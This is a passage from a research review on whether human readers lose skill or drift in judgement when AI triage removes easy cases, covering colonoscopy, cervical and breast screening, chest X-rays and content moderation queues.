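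Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest starting rates fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points, and the other two by about 4 and 1. Regression could explain why the best centres fell furthest. It explains the fall across all four less well, since nobody had picked them for their high rates.

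Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Osmani doubted that doctors averaging almost 28 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits. Earlier research found that doctors' eyes move less across the image when AI is on, perhaps because they wait for it to mark something, and they might keep this habit when they work without it. In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and focus on other parts of the job. They consider this harmful only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool fails.

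The detection rate cannot establish whether the doctors lost skill because it also depends on how many patients have adenomas, just as the share of posts an annotator marks depends on the base rate. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed in either period. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, likewise treats such before-and-after comparisons as early signals.

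### No clear change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, planned their study in advance and followed the same 13 doctors before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics between 2021 and 2025. Six had done more than 1,000 before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

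| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

An odds ratio below 1 means doctors found polyps less often after the AI phase than before it. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's detection without AI changed statistically significantly. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse.

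The less experienced group's apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly reflects who did the procedures. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03, which is almost no change. There could still be some hidden harm, because the last phase came about 17 months after the first on average, and doctors in training might normally improve in that time. Without a group that never used AI, nobody can tell whether using it slowed their improvement.

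The Norwegian results do not flatly contradict the Polish ones. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors runs from a drop of about five points to a rise of about two, and the difference between the Polish odds ratio of 0.69 and the Norwegian 0.93 could be due to chance.

The two teams also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would not last long enough to count as deskilling.

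Another possibility is that the Polish doctors mainly missed small growths, which the Norwegian researchers did not count. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy hardly changed in Poland, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have paid little attention to the AI, since it did not improve their detection, and people lose less skill to a tool they do not rely on.

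Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. They caution that doctors may have improved over such a long period, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

### How a deferred queue differs

The endoscopists in the Polish study had help with both the easy and difficult parts of each procedure, and the researchers then tested them without it. An annotator who sees only deferred cases works on them without help, unless the tool shows a suggested label. A habit of waiting for the machine to mark something may explain the endoscopists' result, but it should affect the annotator much less because she has no reason to wait.

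An annotator who sees only what automation rejects loses contact with the clear cases, and the colonoscopy studies did not test the effect of that loss. On the days without AI, the Polish doctors still examined every patient and saw plenty of healthy bowel. Even if they were proven to have lost skill, that would be little evidence about whether people need easy cases as a reference.

A loss of skill on clear posts might also go unnoticed for a long time, because annotators no longer judge those posts in their normal work. The loss would matter if the model failed and people had to label every post again, or if a manager asked annotators to audit the automatic labels. Clear posts should be easy even for someone out of practice, but the pilots' trouble with navigation suggests people can forget routine steps they once knew well.

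### Whether hard cases build skill

Deferral might make annotators better. Someone who used to spend most of her day on obvious posts now spends all of it on difficult ones, and difficult practice can be more useful. In *Differences in the Time Course of Learning* (Garcia, Kuai and Kourtzi, 2013), people who practised telling very similar abstract patterns apart improved more than those who practised on clearly different ones.

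That comparison leaves out people who get both easy and hard cases, as annotators on the full stream do. *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* (Roads, Xu and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies that include them. In these studies, people who move from easy to hard items commonly do better on new items later than people who train only on hard ones. The easy items may show learners what separates the categories.

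In some experiments, people learned better when they started with hard items, particularly when they had to combine several features to choose a category. The order made no difference when the rule was easy to put into words. Hard examples may force learners to give up simple rules early. For instance, an annotator trained on blatant clickbait might learn to look for capital letters and exclamation marks, while one trained on borderline videos would have to compare the title with what the video shows.

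Roads and colleagues tested the order of easy and hard cases by teaching 62 students to recognise melanomas in photographs. They first asked other people which skin lesions looked alike, and rated a lesion as easy if the ones most similar to it had the same diagnosis. Hard lesions resembled both classes, much like the ambiguous posts that a model defers. Half the students started with the easy images and half with the hard ones, but all of them saw the same 96 images.

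Both groups improved by about the same amount on new images. Two weeks later, the students who had started with easy images had forgotten less about the easy and medium ones, but the groups did not differ reliably on the hard ones. Neither group trained only on hard images, so the experiment cannot show what happens to a recruit who never sees a clear case.

*Benefits of fading in perceptual learning* describes a closer test, an experiment by Ahissar and Hochstein in which few participants learned a difficult visual detection task without any easy trials. Seeing one easy example with the target and one without was enough to help them learn. If this carried over to labelling, recruits might need only a short introduction with clear examples before they joined a deferred queue. The paper also describes experiments in which starting with easy items no longer helped once people knew which feature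 to look at, so a good written guideline might partly replace the easy examples.

Starting with easy cases may not be enough if recruits then see too little variety. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* describes experiments in which novices learned to spot fractures in pelvic X-rays. Those who trained on more images did better on new ones. After several hundred attempts, the best five reached about 90% accuracy, similar to qualified radiologists, although the task was fairly easy to begin with. A deferred queue might contain thousands of different posts and still give recruits a narrow range, because the model has removed both extremes.

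Recruits who get the machine's help while they learn may learn less to begin with. Lenharo reports a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted engineers scored 50% and the others 67%. The trial measured what people learned from one task, so it is weak evidence about their skill years later. It also applies more to labelling tools that suggest answers than to deferral, which leaves the recruit to work out each case.

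The students learning to recognise melanomas found out after every image whether they were right, which annotators rarely do. Bainbridge argued that people develop working knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it succeeds. Without that feedback, an annotator could repeat the same mistake on hundreds of borderline posts. DeepMind's unaided raters did improve between the two waves in which they rated the full set, but that set included the easy sentences.

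## What happens to screening readers when normal cases are removed

Cervical screening laboratories have let machines clear plainly normal cases since the late 1990s, and researchers are now studying the same idea in breast screening. The people who read the remaining cases still see the obvious cancers but no longer see the easiest normal cases. Researchers have counted the cancers found and the hours saved, but have rarely tested whether the readers' judgement changed. In mammography, any change may be small because cancer stays rare even after software has removed half of the exams.

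### Cervical smears, an early precedent

In a Pap test, a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist searches a slide of cervical cells for abnormal ones. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009) describes AutoPap, later renamed FocalPoint, a machine that US regulators approved for first-line screening in 1998. It scores each slide from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of an abnormality. A laboratory can report the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25% of the total, as negative without anyone looking at them. Cytotechnologists read the rest, which the machine ranks by score.

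Archiving a quarter of the slides hardly changes the mix that readers see. If 3 in 1,000 slides showed serious disease and none of those were archived, the rate among the remaining slides would rise to 4 in 1,000.

There seems to be little data on how technologists read the remaining 75% of slides. The studies of this machine that Pantanowitz and colleagues list mostly checked how highly it ranked slides with serious abnormalities, rather than how well technologists read them.

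Researchers know more about interactive systems, which leave every slide with a technologist but direct her to the parts that look most suspicious. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* (Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani, 2011) describes one that shows her the ten fields of view most likely to contain an abnormality. If she finds nothing there, she can report the slide as negative without searching the rest. Such a system removes the less suspicious parts of each slide from her review, rather than whole slides.

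Some laboratories' results shifted when they adopted interactive systems. In one, technologists began to use the category for unclear abnormalities more often. In another, fewer of the women in that category tested positive for human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer. Both changes would be expected if technologists had loosened their threshold for calling a cell abnormal. Pantanowitz and colleagues attribute them to a learning curve and report that they mostly disappeared within months. The virus tests may have helped by giving laboratories a regular check on their unclear cases. At another hospital, Thrall, Russell and colleagues (2008), in *Use of the ThinPrep® Imaging System does not alter the frequency*, compared a year of slides read with and without such a system and found no difference in how often staff used the category.

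The effect on missed disease is also unsettled. The main unfavourable result comes from *MAVARIC* (2011), a British comparison of manual and automation-assisted reading. According to Khalbuss and colleagues, assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for the precancerous changes that usually need treatment, although other studies found it more sensitive. The 8% difference includes abnormal cells that the software never displayed as well as any that it displayed but the readers overlooked, so it cannot show that the readers had become worse.

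### Double reading and the ways AI replaces a read

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In Germany, if either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Double reading catches more cancers, but radiologists spend most of their time on normal exams that a colleague also reads.

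*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of AI in screening programmes. The software's role and the mix of exams left for radiologists varied between studies.

| Role of the software | What radiologists read |
|---|---|
| Second reader | Every exam once, plus those on which the software and the first radiologist disagree |
| Gatekeeper | Every exam except those the software clears as low-risk |
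| Decision referral | The uncertain middle, because the software clears low-risk exams and recalls high-risk ones |
| Risk allocation | Every exam once, and high-risk exams twice |
| Overlay | Every exam as before, with the software's marks on the image |

When the software replaces the second reader, the first radiologist's list doesn't change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's software in Britain's National Health Service, estimates that replacing the second reader would cut reading time by 32%. Gatekeeping and decision referral change the list a lot. In the triage studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, first reads fell by 44 to 70%, recalls fell by 11%, and the cancer detection rate stayed about the same.

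However, Sossavi and colleagues classed only two of the 13 studies as prospective. Most of the others reused stored readings, so they could not detect a change in the radiologists.

### PRAIM and its simulation

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers the PRAIM study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Software tagged 56.7% of the exams as normal, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist called an exam normal that the software had classified as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the region and prompted the radiologist to look again.

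The study compared exams in which at least one radiologist used the software's viewer to exams in which neither did. After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate.

Radiologists who used the viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal, 30 seconds on exams with no tag, and 99 seconds on safety-net exams. Some of the difference must come from the exams themselves, since a plainly normal mammogram is quicker to read with or without a tag. Eisemann and colleagues could not time radiologists who worked without the viewer, so the times do not show how much the tag itself sped up reading.

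The published counts hint that radiologists may have searched less carefully after seeing the normal tag. With the viewer, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. Without it, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. But the comparison is based on 45 cancers, and the difference is at the edge of what chance could produce. The radiologists also chose which exams to read with the viewer, so the two sets may have differed.

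Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag might also have prevented some unnecessary recalls, because radiologists would hesitate to recall a woman whose exam the software had tagged as normal. The unadjusted counts do not support this. Radiologists recalled 1.2% of the tagged exams with the viewer and 1.1% without it.

The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and the recall rate 15% lower. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer exams to read. Reading time would have fallen by less, because the tagged exams were quicker to read. The average times of 39 seconds for tagged exams and 67 seconds for the rest imply a saving of about 46%. The average exam would have taken a third longer (67 seconds instead of about 50), so radiologists would have read fewer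 exams per hour and no easy ones.

This simulation assumes that radiologists would make the same decisions on the remaining exams after the plainly normal ones were removed. It reuses their original decisions, which they made while more than half of all exams were plainly normal. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019) explicitly made the same assumption in an earlier simulation, reported in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*. Their stored readings came from 101 radiologists in laboratory studies where about a quarter of the exams showed cancer, which is even further from screening conditions.

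Removing normal exams would raise radiologists' recall and referral rates even if their decisions stayed the same. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 4.2% of all women and sent 11.8% of exams to a consensus conference. Had they made the same decisions without the exams tagged as normal on their list, they would have recalled 8.1% of the remaining women and sent 20.4% of the remaining exams to a conference. A radiologist who noticed the rise might raise her threshold for recall to bring the rate back down, just as an annotator without feedback might.

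PRAIM accidentally produced something close to the simulated situation. Some radiologists used a tab that listed only the exams tagged as normal, read through them quickly, and then switched to their usual software to read the rest, so the second part of their session had no easy normals. Eisemann and colleagues treated this habit as a bias to correct because it put more of the cancers in the comparison group. They did not use it to test the readers, and it would have been a weak test because these radiologists had just seen many normal exams.

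### What MASAI shows about second reads

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each exam from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or more. Two radiologists read the exams that scored 10, and one read the rest.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main outcome of the MASAI trial, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's test that AI-supported reading was not substantially worse. Sensitivity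 was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) adds that MASAI found 29% more cancers at screening with 44% less reading.

For most women, then, the software could replace whatever the second radiologist added. The trial cannot show how a single radiologist would have done without the software, because it removed the second reading and added the software's marks at the same time.

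At least one radiologist looked at every exam in MASAI, so it might seem to say nothing about lists without normals. But dropping the second read of low-risk exams also changes the mix. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues used an earlier version of the same software, which gave a score of 10 to 72.5% of exams with cancer and, by design, to about 10% of normal ones. Suppose 1,000 women include 6 with cancer:

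- Standard double reading takes 2,000 reads, of which 12 are of an exam with cancer, or 6 per 1,000.
- The MASAI rules take about 1,104 reads, of which about 10.4 are of an exam with cancer, or 9.4 per 1,000.

This estimate implies a 45% cut in reading, close to the 44% the trial recorded. It also implies that exams with cancer made up about 1.5 times as large a share of the reading in the AI group as in the control group. Specificity did not change, so there was no sign that the higher share of cancers made radiologists recall more healthy women. But the radiologists had the AI's scores and marks to guide them, which could have hidden a moderate shift in their own thresholds. The trial also randomised women, not radiologists, so it was not designed to follow individual readers over time.

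### Cancer stays rare after triage

Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues set a cut-off in the middle of the software's scale, which removed 47% of all exams and 7% of the exams with cancer. If 1,000 exams include 6 cancers, this leaves 5.58 cancers in 530 exams, or about 10.5 per 1,000. The base rate rises by three-quarters, but about 989 of every 1,000 remaining exams are still free of cancer.

More aggressive triage gives broadly similar results. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) describe a Norwegian simulation with three-dimensional mammograms in which triage would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

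| Triage | Exams removed | Cancers removed | Cancers per 1,000 exams, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, low cut-off | 17% | 1% | 6 → 7.2 |
| Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, middle cut-off | 47% | 7% | 6 → 10.5 |
| PRAIM simulation | 57% | 1.6% | 6.2 → 14.2 |
| Norwegian simulation | about 70% | 2.7% | 6 → about 19.5 |

The last column is calculated from the published figures, assuming a starting rate of 6 per 1,000 except for PRAIM. The shares of cancers removed in PRAIM and Norway include only cancers that radiologists found at screening, so they leave out any that both the software and radiologists missed.

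People miss more targets when targets are rare, so a higher base rate might help. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this with mammograms. Over nine months, they slipped 50 exams with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. No radiologist reported recognising a test case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 exams, half of them showing cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

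The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

A change of threshold probably explains only part of the improvement. If the radiologists had loosened their threshold enough to raise false positives from 20% to 27%, and changed nothing else, they would still have missed about 23% of the cancers. The rest might be chance, since there were only 50 cancers, or the radiologists might have searched harder because they knew the session was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They also acknowledge that the two settings differed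 in more than the base rate, and that a clinic where half the exams show cancer is impossible to arrange.

The laboratory results are a poor guide to triage, because cancer was almost 50 times as common in the laboratory as it would be in a list with half of the exams removed. The clinic results are a much better guide, because about 1% of the clinic's exams showed cancer when the test cases were included, almost exactly the rate that the middle cut-off would produce. Radiologists missed 30% of the test cancers at that rate.

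The test cases had raised the clinic's base rate from about 0.3% to 1%. Evans and colleagues considered this threefold rise too small to affect the results but did not test that assumption. The middle cut-off would raise the base rate less than twofold.

The formula for the best threshold gives a similar answer. The threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds of cancer, which changes by 0.57 when triage raises the rate from 6 to 10.5 cancers per 1,000, and by 4.6 between 1% in the clinic and 50% in the laboratory. Triage would therefore require about an eighth of the laboratory's adjustment. If radiologists adjusted in the same proportion as they did between clinic and laboratory, their misses would fall from 30% to about 28%. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues were right that a list with a higher share of cancers could make readers more sensitive, but the gain would probably be too small to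 notice, as would any rise in false alarms.

Radiologists would not lose much practice with cancer either. A radiologist who now reads 10,000 exams a year sees about 60 cancers. If triage cut her list to 5,300 exams, she would still see about 56. If the programme reduced its staff instead and she kept reading 10,000, she would see about 105. She would lose the easiest normal exams, and we can't tell from the base rate alone whether that matters.

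### The argument about chest X-rays

Some radiologists think it matters if readers stop seeing normal cases. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider whether British hospitals should let software report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. One product, from Oxipit, already has European approval to do this. British rules currently forbid it because a human must sign every report.

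Nash and colleagues argue that regularly seeing normal X-rays helps radiologists stay confident in calling an X-ray normal. If radiologists saw only abnormal ones, their "calibration" might shift over time and affect their diagnostic thresholds. Calibration here means a reader's sense of where normal ends, not the accuracy of stated probabilities. Nash and colleagues also warn that a list of complex cases could tire radiologists and lead to more errors. They are especially concerned about trainees, since some consider recognising a normal image harder than spotting disease.

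Nash and colleagues argue this without data on radiologists who have worked without normal X-rays, and they do not say in which direction the threshold would move. Radiologists might start to report harmless shadows because they expect every X-ray to be abnormal, or they might start to dismiss mild disease because they see serious disease all day.

The feared situation is also more extreme than current software would create. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which the software caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28 to 67% of normal ones. Radiologists would still receive between a third and nearly three-quarters of the normal X-rays. If half of all X-rays were normal (an invented figure), the normal share of the radiologists' list would fall from 50% to between 25% and 42%.

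That is still a bigger change than in mammography, where nearly every exam remains cancer-free after triage. If radiologists need normal cases as a reference, the problem is more likely to appear with chest X-rays. The normal X-rays that stay on the list would also be the less clear ones, such as those with old scars or unusual anatomy, so a radiologist might see many normal cases but few that look typical.

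### Burnout among radiologists who use AI

The concern about tiredness has some indirect support. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China. After weighting to make the groups comparable, 40.9% of regular AI users had symptoms of burnout, compared with 38.6% of the others. The adjusted odds of burnout were 20% higher among AI users (confidence interval 10% to 30%), and higher still among those who used AI consistently. The difference was mainly in emotional exhaustion. The link was strongest among radiologists with heavy workloads and those less accepting of AI.

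The survey collected data at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether AI caused the burnout. Hospitals with overworked radiologists may be quicker to adopt AI. Before weighting, the AI users interpreted a median of 131 images a day, compared with 100 for the others. After weighting, the medians were 120 and 112.

Liu and colleagues also asked only how often people used AI to interpret images. Most respondents may have used it as an aid on every exam, which gives them more to check without reducing the number of exams they read. The results are therefore weak evidence about triage. In cervical screening, by contrast, Pantanowitz and colleagues report that technologists were less tired and more satisfied with their jobs when an interactive system reduced the area they had to search.

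### Readers before and after triage

A direct test would ask the same radiologists to read the same exams without AI before a programme introduced triage, and again a year or two later. Evaluations of screening triage seem to do this rarely, if ever, and usually measure how the whole programme performs with the software switched on.

In the Danish programme, for example, detection rose from 7.0 cancers per 1,000 exams without AI to 8.2 with it, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and reading work fell by about a third, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Better information from the software is a more likely explanation for the drop in false positives than stricter reading by the radiologists, which would also tend to lower detection. These figures don't measure how the radiologists would perform if the software failed.

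Timing is another limitation of these studies. Eisemann and colleagues note that PRAIM covers an early phase of AI use, and that radiologists may behave differently as they get used to the software. The early shifts in cervical screening faded within months, but a shift in breast screening could instead grow slowly as radiologists forget what the removed exams looked like. The colonoscopy studies tested doctors with the AI switched off, but not after a period without normal cases.

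## How disputed and disturbing queues affect content moderators

Content moderators often have no equivalent of the biopsy that can usually settle whether a radiologist read a mammogram correctly, because experienced colleagues can disagree about a post. Some of what moderators review is also violent, hateful or false. In experiments, repeated exposure slightly changed what people believed and how wrong they thought an act was. No platform seems to have published data on accuracy over time for moderators who see only the content that automation defers to them.

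### How platforms divide the work

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues at Google, 2024) describes five ways to combine a language model with human raters.

| Arrangement | What the model does | What people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | Clears posts that are very likely harmless | Everything else |
| Rapid escalation | Acts on posts that very likely break the rules | Everything else |
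| Autonomous rating | Decides every post | Nothing in the normal queue |
| Validation | Checks people's decisions | Every post, and some of them more than once |
| Assistance | Highlights or explains what may break the rules | Every post, with the model's hints |

Platforms can combine these arrangements, as TikTok does when its model labels the confident cases at both ends and leaves the middle to people.

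Thomas and colleagues tested pre-filtering on a live queue of posts that Google's users had reported, about 90% of them mistakenly. For 30 days, a model judged a sample of 2,700 posts without affecting what happened to them. With a cut-off that caught 95.1% of the violations, it could have removed 41.5% of the posts from the queue. The share of violations in the queue would have risen from about 10% to about 16%, so a moderator who judged 1,000 posts a day would have seen about 163 violations instead of 100. The trial could not test how moderators would respond to this change, because they still judged every post.

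In a separate pilot, the model highlighted key words for raters who had agreed to try the feature. Compared with the previous two weeks, the share of violations they caught over two weeks with highlights rose by 9 percentage points, and the share of their "violation" labels that were correct rose by 11 points. This is a rare published measurement of moderators' accuracy on live work, but it covers only a month and has no comparison group that worked without highlights during the same two weeks.

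Pre-filtering concentrates harmful material in the human queue. Rapid escalation can lower that concentration, because the model handles the most blatant violations itself. In simulations with equal numbers of violating and harmless comments, Google's model could have escalated 61% of the hate speech and 49% of the harassment, with about 95% of its escalations correct. Thomas and colleagues suggest that this could improve raters' well-being. Moderators who get only the posts the model is unsure about may therefore see fewer shocking posts but more that are hard to decide.

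### Disputes on Reddit

Volunteers do most of the moderation on Reddit, with help from bots that remove comments automatically. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities from the five years up to November 2022. They counted a case as disputed if one moderator, human or bot, approved a comment and another removed it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of actions, and 46% of these cases involved a bot. The share of comments in dispute may be lower, because each disputed case includes at least two actions.

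Crude keyword filters caused many of the disputes with bots. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". In 93% of disputes where a bot acted first and a person last, the person restored a comment the bot had removed. A person who agrees with a bot's removal creates no dispute, so this figure doesn't show that bots are usually wrong. It is unclear how many disputes bots started, because Alipour and colleagues report that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person, but also that only 46% involved any bot.

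Alipour and colleagues measured how much a comment's text helped a model predict the final decision. The text helped less in disputes between people than in undisputed human decisions, but it helped more when people had overruled a bot. They also asked several language models to make the decisions. The best, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 on disputes with bots and 0.51 on disputes between people. Guessing would score about 0.5. Newer models may do better, but when two moderators disagree, no model can match both of their decisions.

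A keyword bot removes uncertain comments instead of deferring them to people, who correct its mistakes if they notice them. The Reddit logs therefore don't record work on a deferred queue, but they give an idea of what one might contain if a better model settled the clear cases. For instance, trolling accounted for almost 10% of the disputed cases with a recorded reason but only 5% of the undisputed ones, probably because moderators have to guess what the user meant. Rules about format, such as length limits, caused few disputes. The 24 communities had all chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, so disputes may be less common elsewhere on Reddit.

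### Drift without a settled answer

Alipour and colleagues treated the last action on a comment as the correct one, so when two moderators disagreed, whoever acted last was counted as right. Across 11,587 pairs of contradictory human decisions, the moderator who reversed a decision had been in the role 51 days longer on average than the one who made it. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But junior moderators may also be reluctant to overrule senior ones, which would produce the same pattern regardless of who was right.

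Detailed written policies do not solve the problem. Thomas and colleagues re-examined 400 comments on which Google's model and its human raters disagreed. Of the comments from the hate speech queue, they sided with the model on 49% and with the human raters on 43%, and lacked the context to judge the other 8%. They were not trained raters, so their votes do not establish who was right.

Moderators can still drift in such cases, but it is hard to tell whether the change is a mistake. Suppose a moderator removes a sarcastic insult in March but would allow the same comment in June. She may have become more tolerant, the platform may have changed its policy, or users may have started to treat the phrase as a joke. If her whole team shifts with her, her agreement with colleagues will not fall.

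Discussion can lead moderators to agree more often, but their shared standard may still be wrong. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), annotators who met weekly to discuss examples agreed with one another more than crowd workers who had labelled similar material without feedback. They may have understood the task better or adopted the views of the most persuasive people in the group.

### Fatigue from an unbroken run of hard cases

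Moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Some posts are banal, such as spam. A model that settles the obvious posts removes many of the quick decisions and leaves the ones that take longer.

In an experiment reported in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026), 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. There was no correct answer. People took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur than when the slurs differed, because they had to weigh other details such as the topic and the replies.

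If moderators slowed down by the same proportion, 1,000 decisions that used to take 20 seconds each would take 7.3 hours instead of 5.6. A team that kept its old daily target would have to rush its moderators or extend their shifts. Davidson also found that AI models reasoned at greater length about the kinds of pairs that slowed people down, and he suggests using the length of that reasoning to pick posts for human review. This would deliberately fill the queue with slow cases, but it would be imprecise for individual posts, because the correlation between people's time and the length of the models' reasoning was below 0.2 for single decisions.

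Longer decision times show that hard cases take more effort, but they don't show that hard cases tire people. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of fatigue on a queue of only hard cases. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary labelling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Two of the three annotators also gave more runs of five or more identical labels in the later batches, where agreement fell most steeply. The paper treats this as a sign that they had gone on "autopilot".

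A change in the texts could produce similar figures. With three equally common labels in random order, runs of the same label average 1.5 texts. If one label made up 60% of the total and the others 20% each, the average would be about 1.8, however alert the annotators were. Kappa also tends to fall when one label dominates. With three people and no comparison group, the study cannot separate the effect of tiredness from that of a different mix of texts.

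Over longer periods, researchers have measured moderators' well-being but not their decisions. For *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025), Savio, Balammal and colleagues surveyed 311 moderators at TaskUs, which provides moderation to technology firms. The moderators mainly reviewed highly graphic material, and the company offered all of them resilience training during their shifts. The table shows average scores for the 131 who completed surveys at all three stages of employment. Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering.

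| Measure (each scored from 10 to 50) | 0–3 months | 5–10 months | 11–16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Secondary traumatic stress | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Satisfaction from helping others | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 |

Burnout rose by a small but statistically significant amount and stayed in the questionnaire's low range. The rise in traumatic stress could be due to chance.

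These results may be too favourable. In the first survey, the 180 moderators who did not complete all three surveys averaged about 18.0 for burnout and 21.8 for traumatic stress, both worse than the averages for those who did. Some had not worked there long enough for a third survey, but others may have quit because they were struggling. TaskUs employed the researchers, and there was no comparison group without the training, so the study can't show whether the training helped.

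The moderators' queues were also more varied than a deferred queue would be. Savio and colleagues report that even teams assigned to extreme content saw some harmless and ambiguous posts. As in the survey that linked AI use to burnout among radiologists, nobody measured whether the more exhausted people made worse decisions.

### Desensitisation to harmful material

Much of the evidence for desensitisation among moderators comes from interviews. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes studies in which moderators became emotionally desensitised over time, apparently to cope. But annotators in *Annotator in the Loop* said that toxic content distressed them and reduced the time they were willing to work, and that mixing in positive content helped. If so, a queue without harmless posts might be harder to bear even if it had no more toxic ones.

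These accounts describe moderators' feelings, which do not necessarily affect their decisions. A moderator who no longer flinches at a violent video can still recognise that it breaks the rules. Desensitisation would matter more where the guideline requires her to judge severity, such as whether an insult is bad enough to count as harassment.

The best experiment on this question tested 607 American adults rather than moderators. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron sent news headlines about corporate wrongdoing to participants' phones, five a day for 15 days. One headline described a cosmetics company harming animals. On day 16, participants rated eight headlines they had received and eight new ones. They rated the wrongdoing in the repeated headlines as less unethical, at an average of 79.4 out of 100 compared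 with 80.9 for the new ones, and felt less angry about it.

More repetition had a larger effect, but each additional viewing added less. The published regression implies that seeing a headline 16 times instead of once lowered its rating by about 2.2 points. A shift of that size could change a moderator's decision on a borderline post, though it would not make her approve a blatant violation. A deferred queue may contain many borderline posts.

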